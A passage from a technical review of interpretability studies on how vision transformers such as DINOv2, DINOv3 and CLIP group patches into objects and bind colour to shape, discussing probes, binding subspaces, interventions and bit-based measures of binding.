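Object size makes almost no difference when two patches are up to 10 patches apart. The columns differ slightly at longer distances, but those cells contain few pairs, and some of the pairs come from unusual objects. For example, a 16-patch object can contain two patches more than 15 apart only if it is very thin or in pieces.

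The decline with distance also explains why the probe does badly on large objects. Its accuracy on same-object pairs dropped from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. Singal also found a decline with distance using two other kinds of probe, one of them equivalent to Li and colleagues' diagonal quadratic probe. The size of the decline depended on the probe, with the drop from near to far pairs in DINOv3 ranging from 0.19 to 0.44. The value of λ is therefore less informative about the network than the existence of the decline.

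Singal concedes that the decline is close to what one would expect anyway, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike and any probe that relies on similar features will link them more readily. He does not present the local part as a new mechanism. He considers the floor more important, because the similarity between patches should fade with distance and would not keep distant ones linked. However, the curve covers only pairs from the same object, so a floor of 0.43 is evidence of grouping only if the probe links patches of different objects less often at the same distance. The fitted floor also varies between layers. In DINOv2 it was about 0.5 in the first half of the network and close to zero at the output.

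Singal also tested CLIP and MAE on COCO, using one layer and one probe for each. He measured the AUC, the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. CLIP had an AUC of 0.85, and its signal declined with distance in a similar way (λ ≈ 7.6, *c* ≈ 0.42). MAE had an AUC of only 0.54, so it had almost no signal that could decline. This agrees with the later version of Li and colleagues' results.

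### Confusion between objects of the same class

Singal found that the probe recognised two patches as lying on different objects less often when the objects belonged to the same class. Across layers, this gap peaked at 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. If the probe were reading a label unique to each object, it should separate two dogs as reliably as a dog and a chair.

Two dogs may stand closer together than a dog and a chair, or differ from them in size, and either difference could produce a gap. To remove the effect of distance, Singal sorted the pairs into groups with similar distances, measured the gap within each group and took a weighted average. The gap was still 12.6 points, and matching on size in the same way gave 13.1. A test on partly hidden objects showed that the method can remove a false effect. The probe seemed to group their patches 8 to 10 points better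 than those of fully visible objects, but partly hidden objects in ADE20K tend to be larger. After matching on size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2.

Objects of the same class also look alike, so Singal repeated the comparison with cosine similarity alone, choosing the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error. The gap was then 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, about half its earlier size or less. He concludes that the same-object signal contains a class component beyond the similarity of the raw features. This could also explain the floor, since two patches of one object share its class however far apart they are.

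The probe's training may account for some of the difference. Two patches on the same object always have the same class, while many pairs from different objects do not, so the probe can learn to use class as a shortcut. A probe that relies on class will confuse two dogs more often than plain similarity does, even if the tokens contain enough information to separate them. One could check this by training the probe on data in which every different-object pair shares a class.

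The layers at which the confusion appears are also uncertain. In DINOv2, Singal's gap was largest halfway through the network, at 13.5 points, and smallest at the output, at 4.0. In their work on separating features from object tags, Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite with a photograph of identical cars. The cars were distinct in the middle layers and increasingly merged in the last ones. Singal used many more images but sampled only four layers.

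### Similarity between patches without a trained probe

A trained probe can learn shortcuts from its labels. An alternative is to take one patch, compute its similarity to every other patch in the image, and check whether the most similar patches lie on the same object.

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, measured how similar each patch was to a starting patch, using the queries, keys and values of each model's last layer. They scored the resulting maps with an AUC, the chance that a patch on the same object as the starting patch is more similar to it than a patch elsewhere. Queries from the base-sized DINOv2 reached 0.877, keys 0.870 and values 0.770. MAE's queries reached 0.850. Two ResNet-50 convolutional networks reached only 0.61 and 0.62, even though one was trained with the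 original DINO method, so the training method alone did not produce the effect. Patches outside the object are also farther from the starting patch on average, which raises all of these scores.

For comparison with the models, 72 students saw two dots on a COCO photograph and had to decide quickly whether both lay on the same object. One dot was at the centre and the other was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, with distances matched between same-object and different-object trials. The students answered faster when both dots were on one object, and fastest when those dots were also close together.

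To predict the reaction times, Adeli and colleagues wrote an algorithm that starts at the central dot and repeatedly adds adjoining patches that are similar enough to the region found so far, lowering the similarity threshold as it goes. The predicted time is the number of steps it takes to reach the second dot. The best predictions, based on DINOv2's queries, had a rank correlation of 0.252 with the students' average times, compared with 0.103 and 0.116 for the ResNets. When the dots were on different objects, the algorithm took longer if they were farther apart, but distance made little difference to people's times.

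Adeli, Ahn and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026). They trained a two-layer network on the tokens at the two dots, using about 30,000 new dot pairs, and tested it on the 1,020 trials from the human experiment. Half of these are same-object trials, so guessing gives 50%, and because the distances are matched, linking nearby patches does no better. The base-sized DINOv3 reached 91.9% and DINOv2 89.0%, so proximity can't explain all of the signal in these models. However, the farther dot was only 6 degrees from the centre of a screen 30 degrees wide, so the test did not include the widely separated patches on which Singal's probe did worst.

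In the same test, MAE scored 80.7%, well above two supervised transformers at 70.6% and 72.2%. This reverses the order in Li and colleagues' later version and is hard to reconcile with Singal's near-chance result for MAE. Adeli and colleagues used base-sized models, the last layer and a more flexible readout, whereas Li and colleagues used large models, every layer and a quadratic probe. MAE's tokens may contain same-object information in a form that a quadratic probe cannot easily extract. Until someone tests the same models with both readouts, the evidence supports only ranking DINOv2 and DINOv3 at the top, because they come first in every comparison that includes them.

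Adeli and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt. Versions trained on ImageNet labels reached 60.0% and 67.4%, but one trained to imitate DINOv3 reached 86.7%. A convolutional network can therefore acquire much of the same structure, even though it has no self-attention.

Adeli and colleagues fine-tuned the last block of four supervised models so that the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches matched DINOv3's, while the models continued to classify ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on the dot pairs rose by about 8 to 18 points. The correlation with human reaction times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 in one of the two transformers and to 0.70 in the other, on a scale where 1 is the agreement between two halves of the human group. Fine-tuning the models to match DINOv3's [CLS] token produced no improvement, so the gain came from the relations between patches and not simply from imitating a better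 model.

Similarity between patches can also be used to find objects without labels. TokenCut, an earlier method, treats patches as points in a graph, links them by how similar their last-layer keys are, and cuts the graph into two weakly connected groups. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that last-layer keys contain only part of the available information. For each attention head, they computed three maps, comparing queries with queries, keys with keys and values with values, and averaged them. They then sorted all the heads in the network into five clusters by their maps and kept the cluster with the most heads from the last layer.

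Many of the chosen heads came from earlier layers, and about a third of the chosen heads in the last layer fell outside the cluster. Using only the chosen heads improved TokenCut on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs. The share of images in which the predicted box overlapped a real object by more than half rose from 26.0% to 30.8% with DINOv3 and from 16.2% to 25.7% with DINOv2. Most of the DINOv3 gain came from the earlier layers, since choosing among last-layer heads alone gave 27.5%. When Rawlekar and colleagues used a single kind of map to choose the heads, keys worked best and queries worst, whereas queries had been among the best in the 2023 study. Rawlekar and colleagues also found MAE's maps noisier than DINO's.

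Even the improved method missed in more than two thirds of the photographs. Rawlekar and colleagues acknowledge that it separates foreground from background but does not divide the foreground into individual objects. For example, a map could highlight two dogs against a lawn without showing which patches belong to which dog.

### Local coherence, class and identity

Objects with identical features are a stricter test, because similarity can't help separate them. *I Walk the Line* (2026) trained quadratic probes on images whose objects had the same shape, colour and texture. In a control condition, each patch was rotated in place by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which broke the outlines where neighbouring patches met. The probes regularly did better on the intact images. The signal therefore depends partly on whether contours continue from one patch to the next, as well as on how similar and how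 close the patches are.

Continuous contours are still local evidence, because they connect each patch to its neighbour and connect a whole object only through a chain of such links. Even if the links between distant patches are weak, a later stage could still recover a large object if it could follow the chain, as the algorithm of Adeli and colleagues does. People may do something similar. In Adeli and colleagues' experiment, people responded more slowly when two dots on the same object were farther apart, but they were almost as accurate, with 90% correct for far dots and 92% for close ones. A vision transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a probe that compares two tokens directly cannot follow a chain that the network has not already traced.

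The same-object signal is therefore best understood as a mixture of local coherence and class similarity, with some information about individual objects. It weakens with distance and works less well for two objects of the same class, so it is not a label that every patch of an object shares equally. Still, the probes separate many pairs of objects that share a class, and the distance-matched test shows that DINOv2 and DINOv3 do more than link neighbouring patches. No study has yet matched pairs on both distance and class at long range, so it remains unclear how far the information about individuals reaches across a large object among others of its class. All these measurements concern patch grouping rather than feature binding, which Huang and colleagues tested directly.

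## The proposed binding subspace in vision transformers

A probe can only detect that two patches share an object if their tokens contain something it can compare. Li and colleagues propose that this is a separate component of each token. They write the token of patch *t* at a given layer as

*h*ₜ = *f*ₜ + *b*ₜ,

where *f*ₜ holds the features of the patch, such as colour and texture, and *b*ₜ holds only the information about which other patches belong to the same object. They also propose that the *b* parts occupy a binding subspace, a small number of directions within the token. If this is right, the matching patches of two identical red cars have the same *f* and different *b*, and one could change how patches group together without changing their colour.

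### Binding IDs in language models

The idea comes from research on text. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked for Bob's city. To answer, a model has to associate Bob with Thailand. They proposed that it does this by adding a vector, the binding ID, to the activations of each name and each country. The *k*-th country then has the activations *f*(country) + *b*(*k*), the *k*-th name has a matching ID, and the model answers by finding the country whose ID matches Bob's.

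If France comes first in one passage and second in another, its two sets of activations differ only by *b*(1) − *b*(0), the difference between the second and first IDs. Feng and Steinhardt averaged this difference over 500 samples. They then added the average to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two IDs and make the model place Alice in Bangkok.

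| change to the activations | accuracy, first name | accuracy, second name |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| exchange the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the original passage, so a score near 0 means the model now pairs the names and countries the other way round. Swapping both sets of IDs restores the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the result depends on the specific directions, not on the size of the change.

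Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the IDs simply record each word's position in the text. Their models use rotary position embeddings, which apply a word's position when attention compares it with other words, so they could change the positions of the two names without changing the names' activations. The answers hardly changed, even when the names swapped positions. However, the *k*-th pair still gets the *k*-th ID, so a binding ID is a kind of ordinal number.

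Many linear combinations of binding IDs also worked as IDs, while the model had trouble distinguishing two IDs that were close together, which is the evidence for a continuous subspace. IDs measured on passages about coloured shapes also worked in the task about capitals, with 71% accuracy compared with 33% for guessing. However, Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that models solve in another way, so the mechanism is not universal.

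### Subtracting the tokens of identical objects

For images, Li and colleagues consider two identical objects, A and B, and a patch *i* at the same place on each. Subtracting one token from the other gives

*h*(A*ᵢ*) − *h*(B*ᵢ*) = [*f*(A*ᵢ*) − *f*(B*ᵢ*)] + [*b*(A*ᵢ*) − *b*(B*ᵢ*)].

The patches look the same and have nearly the same surroundings, so the first bracket should be close to zero, which leaves the difference between the binding parts.

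However, only position embeddings distinguish identical patches, so any difference between the two tokens originates in their positions. The network may have turned position into a tag that all patches of a car share, or it may only have kept each patch's location. Li and colleagues assign every such difference to *b*, so *b* includes plain location as well as any object tag.

Li and colleagues use the quadratic probe for ordinary photographs because these rarely contain identical patches. The probe projects each token onto a few directions before comparing it with another, and they treat this projection as the token's binding part. They expect the probe to find directions that isolate *b*, because photographs contain many objects that differ mainly in *b*.

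But the projection can also include features that the probe uses as shortcuts, such as class or a colour that the patches of one car share. It is therefore better described as the part of the token that predicts grouping.

### The test with identical cars

Li and colleagues tested the subtraction on four identical red cars, each cut into patches along the same grid. They subtracted the tokens of car A from the matching tokens of cars B, C and D, which gave three sets of difference vectors. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the first three components, the sets formed three clusters that flat boundaries could separate. Li and colleagues conclude that patches of the same car have closely aligned binding vectors, which lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

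The cars also differ in position, and location alone can produce such clusters. Suppose that the cars stand in two rows of two, and that each token records nothing but its own column and row:

| patch | car A | car B | car C | car D | B − A | C − A | D − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| front wheel | (3, 8) | (23, 8) | (3, 23) | (23, 23) | (20, 0) | (0, 15) | (20, 15) |
| rear wheel | (9, 8) | (29, 8) | (9, 23) | (29, 23) | (20, 0) | (0, 15) | (20, 15) |

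Every other patch gives the same three differences. The result is three perfectly tight clusters, although no token contains an object tag.

DINOv2 seems to have roughly this kind of code. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports linear decoders for token position at every layer of the base-sized model. The decoders' directions spanned many dimensions in early layers but only about two in the last ones, where the position vectors formed a smooth sheet. This would be expected if the network encoded a horizontal and a vertical coordinate.

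The low dimension of the clusters is also weak evidence that the binding subspace is small, because any three cluster centres lie in a plane. Even if each car had a random tag spread over hundreds of dimensions, three components would still separate the clusters. Estimating the size of the subspace would require many more identical objects.

Location varies within an object but a tag does not, so comparing patches within and between objects can separate a tag from a location code. One test uses scenes with two long, identical planks lying side by side, and compares two patches on the same plank with two patches on different planks. Rotating half of the scenes keeps the distance and direction between the patches the same. A location code would produce equally large differences in both cases, while a tag would add a further difference between planks. A simpler control is to repeat the original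 subtraction on an empty road, at the places where the cars stood. If the same clusters appear, they do not depend on the cars.

An intervention would be even more convincing. Swapping the tags of two whole cars should not affect grouping, since the labels are arbitrary. But if the front half of car A received the tag of car B, with its location information left intact, later layers should start to treat that half as part of car B. One could measure this by the attention between the two. To keep location intact, one would first use many unrelated images to estimate how a token depends on its position, then transfer only the remainder of *b*. DINOv3 might be easier to test than DINOv2 because it has rotary position embeddings, so Feng and Steinhardt's method of moving positions could carry over. DINOv2 instead adds the position embedding to the token itself.

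*Into the Rabbit Hull* describes part of such a test, which removed from DINOv2's tokens all the directions that the position decoder used. The main components of the remaining activations still followed the outlines of objects and other coherent regions, so location cannot account for all of the patch grouping. However, the example was a photograph of a rabbit, whose patches resemble one another and differ from the background, so shared features could produce that outline without any tag. Applying the same removal to the four cars would show whether their clusters survive without linearly decodable position.

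### Changes over the layers

Li and colleagues also applied their probe to an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces, including patches on different objects. By the middle layers, it increasingly linked each patch to the rest of its object. In the later layers, it grouped patches by class, giving a patch on one red car high scores with patches on all the red cars.

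The trade-off is clearer in a simpler image of two identical cars and a boat, where deeper layers were better at grouping patches of the same car but worse at separating the two cars. Scores for two patches on the same object were around 0.5 in early layers and moved towards 1 with depth, although some remained near 0 even in deep layers. Scores for pairs with one patch on each car were near 0 before layer 12, as they should be, but then rose gradually, and many had reached 1 by the last of the 24 layers.

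The probe's accuracy on ordinary photographs does not reveal this, because accuracy peaked at layer 18, when the scores between the cars had probably already begun to rise. Exact duplicates are rare in photographs, so the probe can still be accurate at a layer that merges them.

Token position also becomes harder to decode with depth. A linear probe for each patch's coordinates had a markedly larger error from layer 21 onward. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses location to distinguish patches with similar content, then discards it when it is no longer useful. This would explain why identical cars merge, and it fits the view that location had kept them apart. But the cars merge gradually and the position error jumps late, so the two changes coincide only loosely. A trend over depth in one image also can't show that the loss of location causes the merging.

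The base-sized DINOv2 loses exact position earlier. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports that a linear decoder could identify a token's exact place among 256 patches almost perfectly up to layer 8 of 12, after which its accuracy collapsed. This test is stricter than estimating coordinates because being off by one patch counts as a failure. Coarse location remained. Three learned features that were active across the whole dataset indicated whether a token lay on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Late in the network, the representations of two identical cars far apart could therefore still differ in location, even when those of neighbouring patches no longer do so reliably.

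The order of surface, object and class may not hold for every model. In DINOv3, Singal found the most confusion between objects of the same class at the first layer he tested, about a quarter of the way through the network, and about half as much at the three later layers.

Vision transformers trained to compare objects show a different sequence of processing. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether two objects were the same or different. The models often extracted each object's features first and compared the objects in later layers. This task requires the network to represent the two objects separately until it has compared them, even when they are identical. DINOv2's training does not directly reward this separation, so the late merging of the cars may reflect the training objective more than a limit of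 the architecture.

### Attention and the same-object signal

If the network uses the same-object signal, patches should attend more to other patches of the same object. For the image of two cars and a boat, Li and colleagues compared the probe's score for each pair of patches at one layer with the attention weight between them at the next. The correlations in two middle layers were *r* = 0.163 and *r* = 0.201. Both were statistically significant, but by *r*², the scores account for only about 2.7% and 4.0% of the variation in attention.

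Li and colleagues expected only a modest correlation between attention weights and same-object scores because attention has many other functions. In deeper layers, some pairs of patches had high attention weights despite low same-object scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the network reuses some background patches for internal computation, as earlier work on DINO found.

A positive correlation does not show that attention uses the signal. Both measures could be higher for nearby patches, and the reported correlations do not control for distance. Any feature that both the probe and the attention head respond to, such as redness, would also make their outputs correlate. One could test whether attention uses the signal by altering *b* at one layer and measuring how the attention weights at the next layer change.

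### Shuffling and injecting binding vectors

Li and colleagues altered *b* at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large to measure its effect on segmentation. In one experiment, they shuffled the binding parts among half or all of the patches in an image. In the other, which is labelled "injection" in the table below, they used the true outlines of the objects to move each patch's binding part either halfway or completely to the average for its object.

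They scored the results with mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average of a score computed for each region. That score is the area that both the predicted and true regions cover, divided by the area that either covers. If an object covers 100 patches and the prediction also covers 100, of which 80 are correct, the score is 80/120, or about 67%. Semantic segmentation requires only the class of each patch, so two adjacent cars may form one region, whereas instance segmentation requires a separate region for each car.

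| | unchanged | half shuffled | all shuffled | half injected | fully injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| semantic segmentation, mIoU | 44.14 | 41.03 | 39.20 | 44.91 | 43.59 |
| instance segmentation, mIoU | 35.14 | 31.39 | 28.19 | 36.37 | 37.02 |
| DINO loss | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 | – | – |

Complete shuffling lowered the semantic score by about 11% of its original value and the instance score by about 20%. One would expect a larger effect on instance segmentation if *b* separates individual objects, but equally if *b* records location, since location is a good way to tell two similar cars apart.

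DINOv2 does not produce segmentations by itself, so Li and colleagues added linear heads, small classifiers that turn the final patch tokens into regions, and retrained them on the altered activations. A head trained on normal tokens might fail simply because the altered ones are unfamiliar. A retrained head can adapt, so a remaining drop suggests that useful information has become harder to extract. However, retraining the heads does not adapt layers 19 to 24, which process the altered tokens first, so some of the drop could come from those layers' response to unusual input.

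Complete shuffling raised the DINO loss by about 9%. This loss is higher when the outputs for different views of an image disagree more. Li and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the same-object signal serves the training objective, but they left out the other two parts of DINOv2's training loss, and almost any damage to the activations could make the outputs agree less. Feng and Steinhardt compared their edits with random vectors of the same length. Li and colleagues do not report the corresponding control, shuffling a random subspace with the same number of dimensions and a similar share of the activations' variance, so one can't tell how much of either effect is specific to *b*.

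Injection avoids some of this uncertainty, because random damage is unlikely to improve a score. But it also gives the head part of the answer, because an object is easier to segment once all its patches have the same values in the binding subspace, whether those values represent an object tag, a colour or the object's average location. Even so, full injection raised the instance score by only 1.88 points, and the semantic score fell slightly below its original level. Later layers may discard much of what was injected, or averaging may remove differences between patches that help to recognise classes.

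Li and colleagues state that they have not established a causal relationship between object binding and task performance. The shuffling caused segmentation performance to drop, but it is unclear whether it did so by destroying information about objects or information about features that the probe had not separated from object information.

### Later interventions on location

Singal says the natural next step is to intervene on positional information. The nearest published experiment concerns vision-language models, whose language decoders can use a location index to retrieve an object's features (*Visual symbolic mechanisms*, 2025). In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) altered the tokens that the vision encoder, which processes the image, passes to the decoder.

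Cui and colleagues used images of three coloured squares in a row or a column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. Suppose the squares in one image are red, green and blue from left to right, and a second image has the red and blue squares exchanged. They replaced the tokens of the red square in the first image with those of the red square in the second, and did the same for blue. Each colour stayed in the same place in the decoder's input, but any record of location inside the replacement tokens was now wrong. If the decoder relied on that record, its answer should change from red to blue.

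Replacing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer. Replacing a whole strip of tokens, the square plus the background above and below it, did so in Qwen2-VL-7B, even when the replacement came before the first decoder layer. A linear probe trained to read the order of the squares from their own tokens also worked on background tokens in line with them. The encoder therefore spreads information about the layout well beyond the objects, whereas the tag that Li and colleagues propose would belong to an object's own patches.

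This shows that the decoder uses location information from the encoder, but not that the encoder itself uses location to group patches, since the intervention took place after the encoder had finished. The questions were also about left, right, above and below, so the decoder needed location to answer them. In Pixtral-12B, the same replacement had an effect only from about the eighth decoder layer, which suggests that the decoder in that model computes the order itself rather than getting it from the encoder.

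Another of Cui and colleagues' designs comes closer to separating an object index from plain location. They shifted the row of squares so that the right-hand square of one image occupied the same place as the left-hand square of another. The two squares then had the same absolute location but different ranks in the row. They conclude that the encoder represents both absolute and relative position, so its tokens depend on how the objects are arranged as well as on where each patch lies. The same approach could work for the identical cars. If one car stayed in place while the others moved, any change in its binding vectors would have to come from something other than its absolute location.

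## How much colour-shape binding survives in patch tokens and in the summary vector

A small object may not need a tag, because its features can be bound by a shared token. If one patch covers a whole red square, its token can represent both red and square in the same vector. A later stage still has to select that token from among the tokens for the other objects.

A readout can select an object by its combination of colour and shape without having a detector for that combination. Suppose a scene has one red square among blue squares and red circles, and the readout scores each object's token by adding 10 points for red and 10 for square. The red square's token scores 20 and the others score 10. If the readout exponentiates the scores to get weights, as self-attention does, the red square's token gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of any other. The weighted average of the tokens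 is then almost exactly the red square's token. This works because both features raise the score of the same token, which is no longer possible if the tokens are averaged into a summary vector before scoring.

Lepori and colleagues found this kind of binding in CLIP and DINOv2 models that they fine-tuned for same-different judgements. Each object had one of 16 colours and one of 16 shapes, and fitted inside a single patch or a block of four. The researchers searched the objects' tokens for directions that held colour and others that held shape, then replaced the content along one set of directions with content from another image. When two objects differed only in colour, replacing the colour could change the model's answer from "different" to "same". In the early layers, the researchers could change either property without disturbing the other. These models therefore keep an object's colour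 and shape in separate parts of its own tokens and use them in the task. After the sixth layer, object tokens in the CLIP model attended almost entirely to background tokens, so the information may move elsewhere.

### Measuring binding in bits

Huang and colleagues measure how much a representation *Z* reveals about the object code *O*, the list of colour-shape combinations in the scene. The entropy *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about *O* before *Z* is known. If *N* object codes are equally likely, it is log₂ *N* bits. *H*(*O*|*Z*) is the average uncertainty that remains once *Z* is known, and the binding information is the difference:

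*I*(*O*;*Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O*|*Z*).

Some of this information can come from features alone. For example, there might be four equally likely scenes: a red square with a blue circle, a blue square with a red circle, a red square alone, and a blue circle alone. *H*(*O*) is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A list of the features present identifies each single-object scene but is the same for both two-object scenes, so half the time 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the list provides 1.5 bits, or 75% of the total, without recording which colour goes with which shape.

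Huang and colleagues therefore also subtract the information about the feature code *F*:

*I*(*O*;*Z*|*F*) = *I*(*O*;*Z*) − *I*(*F*;*Z*).

The subtraction is valid because the object code *O* determines the feature code *F*. The information *Z* carries about *O* is therefore the information it carries about *F* plus whatever it adds about *O* once *F* is known. In the example, the feature list scores 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 out of a possible 0.5 bits.

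Their main dataset, ColorShape, has 8 colours and 8 shapes, which make 64 possible objects. For each image they chose 6 colours and 6 shapes at random, then 18 of the 36 possible combinations, making sure that every chosen colour and shape appeared. They placed the objects at random without overlap. The test images use 131 feature codes that never occur in training, and each of these allows 8,058,525,440 different sets of 18 objects. This gives

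*H*(*F*) = log₂ 131 ≈ 7.0 bits,

*H*(*O*) = log₂ (131 × 8,058,525,440) ≈ 39.9 bits.

The difference of 32.9 bits is the uncertainty that remains when one knows which colours and shapes are present.

### From a probe's loss to a bound

*H*(*O*|*Z*) depends on the true probability of every object code given the activations, which nobody knows. Huang and colleagues estimate it with a probe that outputs its own probabilities *q*(*o*|*z*). The probe's cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ *q*(*o*|*z*) for the correct code, and it satisfies

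loss = *H*(*O*|*Z*) + *D*,

where *D* is the average cost of the probe's errors in probability and is never negative. The loss is therefore at least *H*(*O*|*Z*), and *H*(*O*) − loss is at most the true binding information.

For example, suppose a representation narrows the possibilities to two equally likely scenes. The best possible probe gives each a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit, which equals the remaining uncertainty. An overconfident probe that always gives one scene 0.9 and the other 0.1 has an average loss of ½ log₂(1/0.9) + ½ log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.74 bits. The extra 0.74 bits come from the probe and would make the representation seem to contain less information than it does.

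Huang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 objects, because a single probe could not practically cover every combination. They gave each probe the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list and added up the losses. The earlier answers matter because the objects are not independent. If 18 of the earlier objects are present, for instance, all the rest must be absent. Without the earlier answers, the loss of a quadratic probe rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

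### Results for the [CLS] vector

The table gives the results for the final layer of DINOv2-Large, in bits and as shares of the 39.9 and 32.9 bits available.

| representation and probe | loss | binding information | beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS], linear | 34.2 | 5.7 (14.3%) | 0.3 (0.8%) |
| [CLS], quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 (44.9%) | 12.5 (37.9%) |
| [CLS], deep network | 20.6 | 19.4 (48.5%) | 13.9 (42.4%) |
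| patch tokens, attention | 3.1 | 36.8 (92.2%) | 31.0 (94.1%) |

For the quadratic probe, the binding information is 39.9 − 22.0 = 17.9 bits. A quadratic probe for the feature code had a loss of 1.6 bits, so it recovered 7.0 − 1.6 = 5.4 bits about features. That leaves 17.9 − 5.4 = 12.5 bits beyond features, or about 38% of 32.9. The linear probe recovered 39.9 − 34.2 = 5.7 bits, which leaves 5.7 − 5.4 = 0.3 bits, or about 1%. (The published percentages, 37.9% and 0.8%, come from unrounded values.)

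The 0.8% figure comes from a linear probe for objects and a quadratic probe for features. A linear feature probe had a higher loss, 4.4 bits, and so recovered only 2.6 bits. Subtracting 2.6 bits instead gives 5.7 − 2.6 = 3.1 bits, or about 9%. The linear result is low with either feature probe.

This happens because the measure subtracts one lower bound from another, and the result is not itself a bound. The estimate of binding is too high if the feature probe misses some information, and too low if the object probe does. *Conditional probing* (2021), a study of language models, suggests avoiding this problem by giving the probe the baseline information together with the representation. Here, an object probe would receive the true feature code as an extra input. Its loss would be at least *H*(*O*|*Z*,*F*), so 32.9 minus the loss would be a lower bound on the information beyond features.

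Huang and colleagues conclude that the [CLS] vector encodes less than half of the binding information. Their probes show only that it encodes at least 48.5%, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that no better probe would find much more. They note that the deep network has about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but lowered the loss by only 1.4 bits. This makes it less likely that the probes missed a large amount of information, but the vector could still encode some in a form that neither probe learned to extract.

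Even so, 13.9 bits is substantial. If the feature code is known, this information narrows about 8 billion possible sets of objects to the equivalent of about 500,000 equally likely ones, while the patch tokens narrow them to about four.

### The form of the information in the [CLS] vector

The large gap between the linear and quadratic probes suggests that the [CLS] vector has few directions that stand for single combinations such as "red square", because a linear probe could use such directions. To learn more about the code, Huang and colleagues restricted the quadratic probe so that objects share weights. The score for a red square becomes

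(*U*_red *x*)·(*V*_square *x*) + *b*,

where *x* is the probe's input. Every red object uses the same matrix *U*_red, and every square uses the same *V*_square. The probe needs only a sixth of the weights, and its loss rises by just 2.4 bits, to 24.4. By the same subtraction as before, it still recovers about 31% of the information beyond features.

The information is therefore mostly systematic. If each of the 64 objects had its own unrelated pattern, a probe built from 8 colour matrices and 8 shape matrices would do much worse. Huang and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of a conjunctive encoding of objects, built from their features.

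A vector can produce this result without any part dedicated to colour-shape combinations if it records features by image region, as the pooled channels of a convolutional network can. Suppose *U*_red extracts the amounts of red on the left and on the right, and *V*_square extracts the amounts of square. With a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, the score is (1, 0)·(1, 0) = 1. With a blue square on the left and a red circle on the right, it is (0, 1)·(1, 0) = 0. The product measures whether red and square are in the same place, which a linear probe can't do when objects may appear on either side.

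Some of the measured information may be about counts rather than pairing. The feature code records whether a colour or shape is present, but not how many objects have it. In these scenes, the colour counts carry about 10 bits beyond the feature code, and the shape counts carry about another 10. A vector that summed the features of all 18 objects would therefore contain about 20 of the 32.9 bits beyond features, more than any probe recovered from the [CLS] vector. But that vector would be identical for two scenes that pair the same features differently.

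The probe with shared weights could also use counts, because a scene with many red objects and many squares is more likely to contain a red square. Exact counts in a simple linear form should have helped the linear probe, so its poor result is evidence against them. But counts in another form, rather than pairing, could still account for part of the 13.9 bits.

### Selecting among the patch tokens

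Huang and colleagues extracted objects from the patch tokens with a probe that works much like the reader in the red-square example. For each of the 64 objects, the probe learns a query *q*, which also depends on its answers for earlier objects. It then averages the patch tokens, weighting each token *s*ᵢ in proportion to exp(*q*·*s*ᵢ), and applies a quadratic readout to the result. When the object was in the image, the highest weight almost always fell on one of the object's patches.

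In the feature probes, the loss for the feature code was 1.3 bits with the best [CLS] probe and 1.2 bits with the attention probe. The [CLS] vector therefore encodes which colours and shapes are present about as well as the patch tokens do, but it encodes much less about how they combine. The comparison favours the patch tokens in one respect, since together they contain far more numbers than the [CLS] vector, which is only as wide as one patch token.

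*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports a test that keeps feature counts fixed. The main model was SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned to match images with captions. Each image had one target, a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these shared the target's colour but not its shape, and others shared its shape but not its colour. A small classifier had to name the target's colour and shape from one of four inputs: the model's own summary vector, the plain average of all 729 patch tokens, an average weighted by a single learned query, or the average of the tokens at the target's true location.

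They then created a partner for each test image by swapping the target's colour or shape with another object's. This changed the correct answer but kept the number of objects of each colour and each shape the same. The classifier got credit only if it was right on both images, which happens 2.8% of the time with random guessing.

| input to the classifier | SigLIP | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
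| summary vector | 3.2% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| plain average | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| weighted average | 93.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| true location | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

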